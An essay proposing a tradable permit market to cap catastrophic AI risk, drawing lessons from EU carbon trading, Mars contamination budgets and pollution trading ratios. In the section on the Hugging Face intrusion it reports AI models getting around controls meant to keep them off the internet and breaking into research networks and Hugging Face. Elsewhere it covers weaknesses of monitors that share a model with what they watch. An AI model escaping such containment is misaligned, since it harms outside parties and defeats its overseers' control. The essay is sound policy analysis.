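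An error in k can matter more than anything else in the formula. If the estimates understate the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 2, the 100 permits represent an annual risk of 1,000 millionths. Adding the 50 millionths from uncovered sources brings the total to about 1 in 950 a year, more than four times what the legislature agreed to.

### Risk budgets in AI frameworks

People who write safety frameworks already know the idea of a budget for AI risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that a developer can treat its risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed, as a "budget" to "spend" on different capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding might give a larger share to the risk of cyberattacks. They prefer to state the tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Their example tolerances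 are much looser than the ceiling in the four-developer market. One allows up to a 10 percent chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, equivalent to 100,000 permits.

Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and they think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Where there is no regulation, they ask each developer to set its own. But if four developers each adopt society's whole tolerance as their budget, the total risk can be four times what society accepts. The tolerance still has to be divided among the developers, and a permit market would do that.

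Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. This standard limits the risk per flight hour, so total risk can grow as planes fly more hours. With 10,000 planes always in the air, it would permit about one failure every 11 years, and with 20,000 planes, about one every 6 years. A permit ceiling would cap total risk, so each system would have to become safer as developers ran more of them.

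Some budgets operate within a single system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide a deployed system's risk among its data, hardware and models, and set a limit for each. They call this a working allocation because the three interact and nobody can be sure which one causes a given risk.

Even within one company, managers have no agreed way of deciding whether its total risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this area underdeveloped. Developers accept or reject risks one at a time and rarely explain how they would combine, say, a risk of economic damage with a risk of mass death. The same review describes a principle from older industries called "globally at least equivalent", under which a manager may accept an additional risk after achieving an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A permit trade applies this principle between companies, so it requires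 a common scale for comparing risks, which AI companies don't yet have.

Anterola and colleagues came closest to such a scale in July 2026, when they tried to turn the companies' differently worded thresholds into common minimum standards. For cyberattacks, they built a model of expected harm but used their own illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed monitoring whether progress speeds up. A regulator setting a ceiling on the largest catastrophes would therefore have no published figure to adopt for biological weapons, one of the most likely ways for a misused model to kill millions of people.

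### When spacefaring nations shared out a probability

In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, divided a small probability among countries. It wanted to keep microbes from Earth off Mars until researchers had looked for life there, so it set a total contamination risk of 1 in 1,000 (1,000 in a million) for the whole period of exploration, which it assumed would last about twenty years. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 440 in a million, and all other countries shared the remaining 120 in a million. Countries could not trade their shares.

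Engineers worked out how much of its share a mission would use by multiplying the number of microbes on board by the chances that a microbe would survive the journey, reach the surface and grow there. The chance of growth was close to guesswork. NASA assumed it was one in a million for the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. In 1978 a committee of the US National Research Council put it below 1 in 10 billion for most of the planet's surface layer. A lander that used 100 millionths of the American share by the first figure would use at most a hundredth of one millionth by the second, with the same microbes on board.

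*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (DeVincenzi, Stabekis and Barengoltz, 1983) recommended moving away from these calculations because nobody could estimate the inputs well enough. COSPAR agreed the following year and adopted a policy that sorted missions by destination and type and prescribed precautions for each, such as assembling a spacecraft in a clean room and counting the microbes on it. COSPAR kept a numerical limit for a few places, including Jupiter's moon Europa, where a mission must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating an ocean. In 2012 another National Research Council committee recommended replacing that calculation with a series of yes-or-no questions.

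COSPAR divided up the total with little trouble, but calculating how much of its share each mission used was difficult, and nobody could check the answer afterwards. When the Soviet lander Mars 2 crashed in 1971, scientists abroad could not independently verify how thoroughly its builders had sterilised it. COSPAR solved the problem by regulating things that an inspector could count, as Dales had proposed for pollution.

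### A carbon cap set without a baseline

Governments set the first cap in the European Union's carbon market before anyone had measured the emissions it covered, although inspectors could measure them. The EU Emissions Trading System opened in January 2005 with a three-year trial called Phase I. It covered about two billion tons of carbon dioxide a year from more than 10,000 power stations and factories in 25 countries. The overall cap was the sum of national allocation plans, in which each government stated how many permits it would issue and to whom. The European Commission could reject a plan or demand cuts.

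The governments had national energy statistics but usually no verified record of individual plants' emissions. They asked companies for recent figures, on a tight schedule and mostly without independent checks, and then added growth forecasts. Companies received nearly all their permits free on the basis of these figures, so they gained from reporting high ones. Governments also had a reason to be generous, since a strict plan would burden their own industries while competitors in neighbouring countries paid less.

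The number of permits issued depended on unverified claims, but plants had to surrender enough permits to cover their verified emissions. They monitored these emissions, mostly by recording the fuel they burned, and paid an independent verifier to check the results. Permits for each year's emissions were due by the end of the following April. A plant paid €40 for each missing permit and still had to make up the shortfall.

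For more than a year, traders had to guess the difference. The price rose from under €10 a ton in early 2005 to about €30 in April 2006. Late that month several governments, including the Dutch and the Czech, released their first verified figures, which showed that plants had emitted less than their permits allowed. The price halved within about a week and was near €10 by mid-May, when the Commission published the figures for most of the EU. It recovered somewhat over the summer, but plants could not carry spare permits into the next phase, so the surplus became worthless as the trial neared its end. The price fell below €1 in early 2007 and to a few cents by December.

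A surplus of permits can mean that a government issued too many or that plants cut their emissions to save money on permits. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, tried to separate the two explanations. Across 2005 and 2006, emissions were about 3 percent below the number of permits. Ellerman and Buchner estimated what the plants would have emitted without a carbon price by adjusting the baseline figures in the national plans for economic growth and trends in energy use. Actual emissions were well below this estimate, but inflated baselines could explain part of the gap. Allowing for that, Ellerman and Buchner thought that plants had probably cut between 50 and 100 million tons a year.

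Three percent of two billion tons is 60 million. If Ellerman and Buchner were right, emissions without a carbon price would have been somewhere between 10 million tons below the number of permits and 40 million tons above it, so governments had issued roughly as many permits as plants would have used anyway. Some of the surplus still came from real cuts that plants made while the price was high. Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, also found both effects, estimating that over the three years governments issued about 280 million permits too many and plants cut 247 million tons.

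### What the reforms could fix

The verified emissions for 2005 gave the Commission the baseline it had lacked. It used them to check governments' plans for the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, and cut the proposed totals by about 10 percent. The fine rose to €100 a ton. From 2013, a single European cap that falls every year replaced the national plans, and common benchmarks replaced each government's own rules for free permits.

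A verified baseline did not prevent another surplus. The recession that began in 2008 cut industrial output and with it the demand for permits. Companies also bought cheap credits from projects outside Europe and surrendered those instead. By 2013 they held about two billion unused permits, roughly a year's worth, and the price had fallen below €5. In 2019 the EU started a reserve that automatically withholds permits from auction when the surplus is large, and since 2023 it has cancelled part of what the reserve holds. The regulators could make all these corrections because they knew from verified emissions how many permits companies had needed each year.

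Developers could inflate a baseline in a risk market too. Suppose that before the market opens, the four developers persuade the regulator that they impose 400 millionths of risk when they actually impose 200. The regulator wants to halve the risk, so it issues 200 permits. If its later estimates are accurate, the developers need only 200 permits even if they cut nothing, and the price falls to zero. As in Europe, the regulator can see the mistake and issue fewer permits the next year.

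Now suppose that the regulator issues 100 permits, as it should, but every official estimate is half the true risk. The developers appear to impose 100 millionths of risk in total, so again none of them has to cut anything and the permit price is zero. Every developer surrenders the number of permits its official estimate requires, and the official total equals the ceiling, but the true risk is 200 millionths, twice what the regulator meant to allow. The regulator might well conclude from these records that AI is safer than it had feared and that a looser ceiling would do no harm.

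In Europe, verified emissions showed that the baselines were inflated because they were calculated from a separate source, the fuel that plants had burned. In a risk market, the number of permits surrendered would come from the regulator's own estimates, so publishing the yearly total would not check those estimates. A three-year trial would not help much either, since it would only produce more estimates made by the same methods.

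The regulator could partially check the estimates by hiring a second team to reassess a random sample of systems without seeing the first team's figures. It might issue 80 of the 100 permits at the start of the year and hold back the other 20 until the second team reported. If the second team's estimates averaged 50 percent higher, then by those estimates about 67 permits would already use up the ceiling of 100, and the regulator would have issued too many. A second team could catch carelessness and, if it gathered its own evidence, could also catch developers making their systems look safer than they are. It would probably miss a danger that nobody in the field had thought of, so the ceiling has to include a margin for that kind of error from the first year.

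## Whether risks from different systems can be added and traded one for one

In the four-developer example, the regulator adds holdings of 10, 10, 40 and 40 permits and treats the sum, 100 millionths, as the yearly chance of catastrophe. Strictly, that chance is the probability that at least one of the four systems causes the catastrophe, called a union probability. It depends on how likely each system is to fail and whether the systems tend to fail together.

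### When the sum is accurate

Systems are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of them fails is then the product of their separate chances of not failing, so the union probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If two systems fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that at least one fails is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The plain sum is too high by p₁p₂ because it double-counts the case in which both fail.

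The correction is negligible in the example, where the four holdings give a union of 99.9967 millionths instead of 100. When probabilities are large, the sum overstates the union much more. Two systems that each have a 0.1 chance of failing have a union of 0.19 instead of 0.2, and ten such systems have a union of 0.65 instead of 1. Anterola and colleagues use the formula in their model of cyberattacks, for an intruder who can enter a network either by phishing or through a software flaw. Those probabilities may well be large enough for the difference to matter.

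A regulator could make addition exact by measuring permits in units of −ln(1 − p), where p is a system's chance of failing, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A system with a 0.1 chance of failing would need 0.10536 units. Two such systems would need 0.21072, which converts back to a combined chance of 1 − e^(−0.21072) = 0.19 that at least one fails. In the four-developer market, though, C would need 40.0008 permits instead of 40. Logarithms are worth using only under a very loose ceiling, such as the 10 percent a year that Campos and his co-authors used as an illustration.

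### When systems share a flaw

AI systems from different developers could fail together because the developers train on much of the same text, copy one another's published methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers. A single flaw or event that would make several systems fail at once is called a common cause.

If C and D have both adopted a training method with a hidden flaw, and their systems can fail only together and only because of that flaw, their 80 permits cover a single chance of 40 millionths. The chance that at least one of the four developers' systems fails is then about 10 + 10 + 40 = 60 millionths.

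In this situation a trade can change the total risk without changing the number of permits. Suppose D adds a safeguard that stops three quarters of its system's failures. Its estimate falls from 40 to 10, and it sells the 30 spare permits to A. D's safeguard does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because C's system would still fail in all the same cases, but A's additional 30 millionths increase it. The developers still hold 100 permits between them, and the union has risen from 60 to 90. Trades in the other direction lower the union. If instead A sells five permits to C and B sells five to D, and C's and D's failures still coincide, the union is 5 + 5 + 45 = 55.

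None of these trades breaches the ceiling. The probability of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, however the failures are related (Boole's inequality). It also cannot be lower than the largest of them. With holdings of 10, 10, 40 and 40, it must lie between 40 and 100.

Adding the risks is therefore safe, but it can be expensive. A regulator that knew about the shared flaw could issue 140 permits. The price would fall from $40 million to $24 million, and the developers would hold 26, 26, 44 and 44 permits. The union of their risks would be 96 millionths, still under the ceiling, and they would spend $720 million on cuts instead of $2 billion. But if C's and D's flaws turned out to be separate, the 140 permits would allow 140 millionths of risk. To keep the expected total at or below 100, the regulator would have to be at least 91 percent sure that the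 two systems could fail only together.

I don't expect a regulator to reach that level of confidence soon. Even Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack, though there is far more data on cyberattacks than on extinction. The regulator would do better to add the estimates and accept that it may be stricter than the legislature asked it to be.

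A common cause also has to make several systems likely to fail together before it much lowers the union, the probability that at least one fails. Suppose four systems have estimates of 25 millionths each, which sum to 100 millionths. If they have a 1-in-10,000 chance of sharing a flaw that gives each a 25 percent chance of failing, the union is 68 millionths, because several would often fail at once if the flaw were present. If they instead have a 10 percent chance of sharing a flaw that gives each a 250-in-a-million chance of failing, the union is 99.96 millionths, because even with the flaw, two failures in the same year would be very unlikely. A shared flaw of the second kind matters mainly because its discovery would raise all the estimates at once.

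Even when failures coincide, a lower union may not mean less danger. If C's and D's systems failed together and each blacked out a different continent, the damage would equal that of two separate blackouts. The expected number of failures is 100 millionths whether or not they coincide, so for harms short of extinction the sum may describe the danger better than the union does.

### When the sum is too low

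Boole's inequality guarantees that total risk stays under the ceiling only if each official estimate covers the system's risk when it runs alongside all the others. An evaluator who tests one model at a time will miss dangers that arise only when models are used together. For example, A's model might be good at designing a virus but refuse to help anyone make it, while B's might give laboratory instructions to anyone who already had a design. Each might be rated at 10 millionths when tested alone. If using them together adds another 30, the four developers impose 130 millionths of risk while holding 100 permits.

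Developers acknowledge that their risks are connected. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's statement that its framework can reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem". In practice, it is hard to decide who should surrender permits for the extra 30 millionths. If the regulator goes by order of release, B must cover all of it because it came second. If each developer must cover the risk that would disappear without its model, A and B surrender 40 permits each, a total of 80 permits for 50 millionths of risk.

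The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide such a total in 1953. The regulator would calculate how much risk each system adds under every possible order of release and charge the average. A and B would owe 25 permits each. In the earlier case, C and D would owe 20 each for their common flaw. In both cases, the total permits surrendered would match the union.

This method makes the shares add up to the total risk, but it can produce odd charges. When a safeguard lowers D's own chance of failing from 40 to 10, D's share of the common risk falls from 20 permits to 5 and C's rises from 20 to 35. C would owe another $600 million because a rival had become safer, even though the total risk was the same. The regulator would also need an estimate for every combination of systems, which means 15 estimates for four systems and 1,023 for ten. For their own risk budgets, Banerjee and Raju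 suggest the more modest approach of adding terms for interactions among AI systems where those interactions seem important. With ten systems, the regulator would have 45 pairs to consider and could probably ignore most of them.

Common causes are far more dangerous when one system guards another. If C's model causes a catastrophe only when it misbehaves and A's monitoring model misses it, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the combined chance is one in a million if the failures are independent. Nuclear engineers allow for failures that also disable backup pumps and generators, and often assume that about a tenth of failures do so when they have no better data. Under that assumption, the chance that A's and C's models fail together is about 100 in a million. If the failures were treated as independent, C would surrender one permit for a risk that takes up the entire ceiling. An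 evaluator should therefore give a developer little credit for a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches.

One company's decisions can also change the risk from other companies' systems. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker safety thresholds, others come under pressure to match it. Suppose A's release leads its three rivals to shorten their testing, which raises each one's risk by a fifth. A has surrendered ten permits, but its release has also added 18 millionths to the risk from the others. If the regulator notices, B, C and D must obtain another 18 permits, and the resulting rise in price forces risk cuts somewhere in the market. The ceiling holds, although A's rivals pay for most of the effect. If the regulator keeps using estimates from before the testing was shortened, it will record 100 millionths when the true figure is 118.

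### Unequal harms

One-for-one trading also makes sense only if the catastrophes are equally bad. Separate ceilings would stop developers from trading the risk of a 50-death attack one for one with the risk of extinction, which would kill about 166 million times as many people. But even the higher category, catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, covers deaths from 830 million to 8.3 billion. If A sells ten permits that covered a risk of 830 million deaths and C uses them for a risk of extinction, expected deaths rise from 8,300 to 83,000.

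A severity weight would correct this by requiring C to hold ten permits for each millionth. Anterola and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misuse, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They also apply a multiplier for how a company releases its model. This multiplier is 1 for a model the public can use over the internet, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for a model anyone can download and modify. But they measure harm in a separate unit for each domain, so their method gives no exchange rate between, say, stolen money and pandemic deaths.

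Any weight given to extinction is partly a moral judgement. If only people alive today count, extinction should weigh ten times as much as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Someone who also counts the generations that would never be born will want a far higher weight. The legislature should choose the weight, because a regulator that picked it quietly would be deciding how much extinction risk developers could add in return for making smaller disasters less likely.

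### Separate markets for separate harms

Economists faced the problem of unequal harm in air pollution, where the damage from a ton depends on the wind and on who lives downwind. Montgomery analysed a market in which permits covered pollution at particular places, called receptors, instead of emissions at the chimney. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) describes this market using a coefficient d, the amount by which one unit of a plant's emissions raises the concentration at a receptor. A plant that emits e units must hold d × e permits for each receptor it affects, with a different d for each. Competitive trading then meets the standard at every receptor at the lowest total cost.

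Every receptor needs its own market. Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) considered the resulting administrative complexity the system's chief problem. Krupnick and colleagues thought the work would fall mainly on the plants, which would have to assemble a portfolio of permits and might buy in one market while selling in another.

Separate ceilings for larger and smaller catastrophes would work in the same way, with each type of catastrophe treated as a receptor with its own market. Two or three such markets would be manageable.

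Separate markets would not solve the problem of common causes. Smoke from two chimneys adds up at a receptor, but C's 40 and D's 40 total only 40 because they come from the same flaw. A market for that flaw alone would also have only two participants. Montgomery began his paper with a similar worry about a scheme by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which defined a new commodity for each combination of polluter and victim. Each market would have had one buyer and one seller, with nothing to push them towards a competitive price.

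Krupnick and colleagues preferred a compromise they called pollution offsets, in which plants could trade emissions permits only on terms that kept every receptor within its standard. This rule, applied to the union probability, would allow D to sell 30 permits to A, since the union would rise to 90 and the ceiling is 100. Montgomery had analysed a stricter rule that would block the sale, because it forbids any trade that raises pollution at any receptor. Krupnick and colleagues showed that the stricter rule could also keep plants from reaching the cheapest outcome.

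Either rule would require the regulator to recalculate the union before each trade, using its guesses about shared flaws. If the ceiling applies to the plain sum, the regulator doesn't need to make those calculations for shared flaws. It should check only trades that could create a dangerous combination, such as when B wants to buy permits for a model that would make A's much more harmful.

### Trading ratios

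A simpler remedy is a trading ratio, which sets how many permits from one source are needed to replace one permit from another. American water regulators use trading ratios when a sewage works or factory pays farmers to reduce runoff instead of cleaning up its own discharge. Runoff is harder to measure than discharge from a pipe because it depends on the weather and seeps from whole fields. According to a literature review from NEIWPCC (2021), a water pollution commission in the north-eastern United States, most programmes set the ratio above one, so the buyer must purchase more than one unit of reduction from farms for each unit it fails to cut itself.

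Doubt about the farmers' reductions may not be enough to justify such a ratio. Malik, Letson and Crutchfield (1993), in *Point/Nonpoint Source Trading of Pollution Abatement*, found that the best ratio depends on the relative cost of enforcing the two kinds of reduction as well as on the uncertainty. They also found that uncertainty sets no lower limit on the ratio. For example, if better farming makes runoff both smaller and less variable, and the heaviest runoff does most of the harm, a unit cut on a farm could be worth more than a unit cut at a factory.

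In a market in probability, vagueness alone does not justify departing from one-for-one trading, just as it does not justify a margin in the ceiling. The regulator has a better reason for a higher ratio if it suspects that developers overstate their cuts, but it ought to correct their official estimates instead. Suppose only half of each claimed cut is real, so that two of A's spare permits should replace one of C's. If the regulator raised the ratio without correcting A's estimate, A would still surrender too few permits for its own system, and only its buyers would need extra permits to make up for the error. If the regulator both raised the ratio and corrected the estimate, it would penalise the same doubt twice.

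Ratios can also reflect how much harm each source does. Muller and Mendelsohn explain in a Cato Institute article that if a ton from one plant does three times as much harm as a ton from another, the first plant should need three of the second plant's permits to emit it. In their original study, *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), they estimated that such ratios would have saved between $310 million and $940 million a year in the sulphur dioxide market. They expected much larger savings from setting the ceiling on emissions correctly and covering more sources, which suggests that an AI regulator should focus on its ceiling before it refines its ratios.

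Badly estimated trading ratios can raise costs by as much as good ones lower them. In the first case for the four-developer market, a catastrophe caused by C or D would kill twice as many people as one caused by A or B. The regulator requires C and D to hold two permits for each millionth of catastrophe probability, so they cut their risk more because each millionth they cut saves them two permits. In the second case, shown in the last two rows of the table, the regulator mistakenly uses the same rule when all four catastrophes would be equally bad. Harm is measured in units of the harm covered by one of A's permits, and the regulator adjusts the ceiling so that this rule and one-for-one trading leave the same amount of harm.

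| True harm from C and D | Trading rule | Cut by A and B, each | Cut by C and D, each | Harm remaining | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | One for one | 40 | 10 | 180 | 2,000 |
| Double | Two for one | 30 | 15 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Equal | One for one | 40 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Equal | Two for one | 33.3 | 16.7 | 100 | 2,222 |

The ratio saves $200 million if it is right and wastes $222 million if it is wrong, so a regulator who adopts it breaks even on average if it has about a 53 percent chance of being right.

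Errors in estimating the cost of cuts can also spoil the result. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) shows that damage-based rules are always better under perfect information. But for a large American emissions market, it estimates that damage-based trading would have left society worse off than the one-for-one trading that took place, because reducing pollution cost more than expected. A tax that varied with damage kept its advantage despite the unexpected costs. Nobody has a good estimate of what it costs to remove a millionth of catastrophe risk, so an AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. It should use trading ratios only for differences that are large and fairly certain, such as the difference between a local disaster and extinction.

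### Credits for making others safer

One developer's work can make other people's systems less dangerous. A company might publish a method for detecting deception in models, or use its model to find and repair flaws in the software that runs power stations. If developers must pay for permits to cover the risk they add, it seems only fair to reward them for the risk they remove.

When one company in the market lowers another's risk, an ordinary sale can often provide the reward. If A develops a tool that lowers C's and D's estimates by ten millionths each, they save 20 permits worth $800 million and would pay A up to that much for it. Giving A 20 new permits as well would count the same improvement twice. C and D would sell the permits they had saved, A would sell its new ones, and the total risk would rise from 100 millionths to 120. If A publishes the tool and so cannot charge for it, the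 regulator could reward A without raising the total by giving it some of the 20 permits that C and D no longer need.

New credits are easier to justify when the work reduces risk from sources outside the market, such as downloadable models. Under the formula that sets the ceiling, a project that lowers outside risk from 50 millionths to 30 allows 10 more permits rather than 20, because the regulator assumes that each permit represents about two millionths of true risk.

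The regulator would then have to show additionality, meaning that the reduction would not have happened without the credit. A company that sells security software will repair flaws anyway, so giving it permits for those repairs would add risk without any extra reduction to offset it. Carbon markets have a discouraging record on additionality. Under a United Nations scheme that supplied many of the cheap foreign credits in Europe's market, factories earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when they make a refrigerant. Some appeared to produce more of the gas to earn more credits. An AI developer could similarly release a risky model and then claim credits for defending against it.

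For common harms, a regulator could test additionality by experiment. It might offer a defensive tool to a random half of the hospitals that wanted it, then compare break-ins in the two groups over the following year. It could also refuse credit for any project that the company had announced before applying, or that would have been profitable without the credit. The experiment would show whether the tool prevented ordinary attacks. Someone would still have to judge how much that changed the chance of extinction, and the applicant would be trying hard to persuade them.

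Even the direction of a system's effect on risk can be uncertain, because a model that helps defenders find flaws will also help attackers find them. In a comment on damage-based trading, Fraas and Lutter (2012) pointed out that estimated damages from nitrogen oxides were negative in many urban counties, which implies that more pollution would do good there, and that trades based on such figures could increase emissions. They also argued that damage estimates for individual sources were not ready for use in regulation. Muller and Mendelsohn (2012) replied that negative damages and statistical uncertainty in the ratios were both important, and discussed how to handle them. An AI regulator could avoid part of the problem by never letting an official estimate fall below zero, so that nobody could earn permits by running more copies of a supposedly protective model.

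Paying for defensive work with money would be simpler than with permit credits. If the regulator auctioned the 100 permits in the example, it would raise $4 billion a year, and it could spend some of that on grants and prizes for tools that make everyone safer. If a grant went to work that would have happened anyway, the public would lose the money, whereas a credit given for the same work would let a developer run a more dangerous system.

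## Who must hold permits, and when

The four-developer example treats each developer's yearly risk as a single amount. A real developer spends months training a model, uses it internally, releases it and then keeps changing it. The law must specify the market's point of obligation, meaning which of these events requires permits and whether the developer, its suppliers or its customers must surrender them.

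### One model from training to update

Suppose C starts training a model in January. At first the model only learns to predict text, so the main danger is that somebody steals it. Later in training it practises writing and running programs, and it could then do damage itself. C can stop the run at any time, because every copy is on C's own computers. But C knows little about the finished model at this stage and has to extrapolate from smaller models and tests of unfinished versions.

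In April, C's staff begin to use the model. Many copies work on the company's code, perhaps including the code for the model's successor, and some may have weaker safeguards than the version customers will get. C can now test the finished model, and it can still shut down every copy if somebody notices trouble in time.

C releases the model to paying customers in October. Some of them will try to misuse it, but C can watch what they do and can withdraw the model as long as it runs on C's computers. The following July, C gives it new tools and lets it work for longer without supervision. This update could make the model more dangerous without any new training, and some earlier test results would no longer apply.

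Some of these risks arise once, while others continue for as long as the model runs. In this example, training carries a one-off risk of 4 millionths, which requires 4 permits. Internal use carries 12 millionths a year, so six months of it requires 6 permits. After release, internal and public use together carry 40 millionths a year, so the last three months require 10. C therefore needs 20 permits for the model in the first year. In the second year, the July update raises the yearly rate from 40 to 60, so C needs 50. If only release required permits, C would surrender 10 in the first year, and half of that year's risk would not count toward the ceiling.

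### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A duty that begins at release might never apply to some dangerous models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model available only inside OpenAI. In an update that month, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release that model and had since deactivated and encrypted it.

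Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that GPT-5.6 Sol, a less secret OpenAI model, also took part. A duty to hold permits from release could have covered Sol, but presumably based on the estimated risk of the version customers use, while the models in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

The intrusion shows that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, though nobody has described the intrusion as a catastrophe and it provides little evidence of how likely one is. It also shows that evidence can be available well before the harm. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents (models carrying out tasks on their own) using an improvised message board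 to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Requiring permits for internal use would not have prevented this by itself, because an estimate made before the test would probably have missed the message board. The regulator would also have had to require the developer to stop work after such an alert until someone made a new estimate. That rule would give developers a reason to make their alarms less sensitive, so the penalty for failing to report an alert would have to exceed the cost of the extra permits.

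Charging for tests could also discourage testing, which would make the estimates worse. The charge should depend on how the developer runs the test. Suppose a cyberattack test carries 2 millionths of risk on a shared network, which requires $80 million in permits, and 0.1 millionths on a physically separate network, which requires $4 million. The developer would then be willing to pay up to $76 million for the separate network. If the developer still found the test too expensive, the regulator could pay for it, since other developers and the public also benefit from the result.

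### The triggers in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. But most of the developer's duties begin when the model goes on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research prototype like OpenAI's could well fall under that exclusion.

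California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and goes somewhat further in covering internal use. As Anthropic explains, the law requires developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Little more than two months passed between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI and the break-in, so a quarterly summary might have arrived too late.

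Computing power is a poor measure of danger, so a permit market could use these thresholds only to decide who must apply for an official estimate, and then charge according to that estimate.

### Amodei's outline and the waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed moving the legal triggers earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would assess a frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally. A regulator could block training or internal use as well as release. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power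 and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no values.

Stopping before training begins is at least feasible. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until January or later, although no incident had prompted the delay.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help build its successor. An agency could extend the wait, and the model could do safety work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

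A waiting period is a limit that nobody can trade, so every developer has to wait, even if delay costs it ten times as much as it costs a rival. Letting developers trade days would save money but could defeat the purpose, because extra days spent testing the seller's model would reveal almost nothing about the buyer's. Suppose that testing a model for t days finds a hidden flaw, if there is one, with probability 1 − e^(−t/30). Two developers that each waited 60 days would each have an 86 percent chance of finding a flaw in their own model. If one waited 120 days and sold its rival the right to skip the wait, the seller's chance would rise to 98 percent and the buyer's would fall to zero, for an average of 49 percent.

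A permit market that charges more for untested models already gives developers a reason to wait, but that incentive depends on an accurate risk estimate when the regulator knows least about the model. A fixed wait requires only a judgement that the new model is significantly more capable than the last, so it is a useful addition to permits. It is no substitute for a ceiling on risk, because it limits how often new generations of models appear but not how dangerous each one is. If training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26.

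Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, called the proposed waits "too fast", Common Dreams reports. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a more basic objection, that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously with official approval. This objection counts at least as strongly against a permit market, where developers would have paid for that approval.

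The blog thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game. It complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and uses another policy for its real decisions. At $40 million per permit, developers would have more to gain from gaming these reports than they do now, so evaluators need their own access to the model and the company's records.

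### Suppliers, developers or deployers

A carbon market can require permits from the companies that produce, import or distribute fuel (an upstream market) or from those that burn it (a downstream market). The EU's market for power stations and factories is downstream. California also requires permits from suppliers of petrol and natural gas, because it could hardly collect them from every driver and household.

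Charging upstream works for carbon because a ton of a given fuel releases nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. It also needs far fewer participants. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) estimated that a tax on a few thousand companies could cover about 80 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions. The supplier raises its price, and everyone who uses the fuel has a reason to use less.

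Unlike coal, the same chip can be used to forecast the weather or to help design a virus, and its maker cannot know which at the time of sale. A chip maker that had to surrender permits would add the same average charge to every chip, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, know more about their customers but usually don't know what a model can do. Requiring permits from either chip makers or cloud companies would in effect be simply a charge on computing power.

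Suppliers would be more useful as gatekeepers. A cloud company could report how much computing it provided and refuse to start a large training run until the developer showed that it had enough permits. The developer would still be responsible for surrendering the permits.

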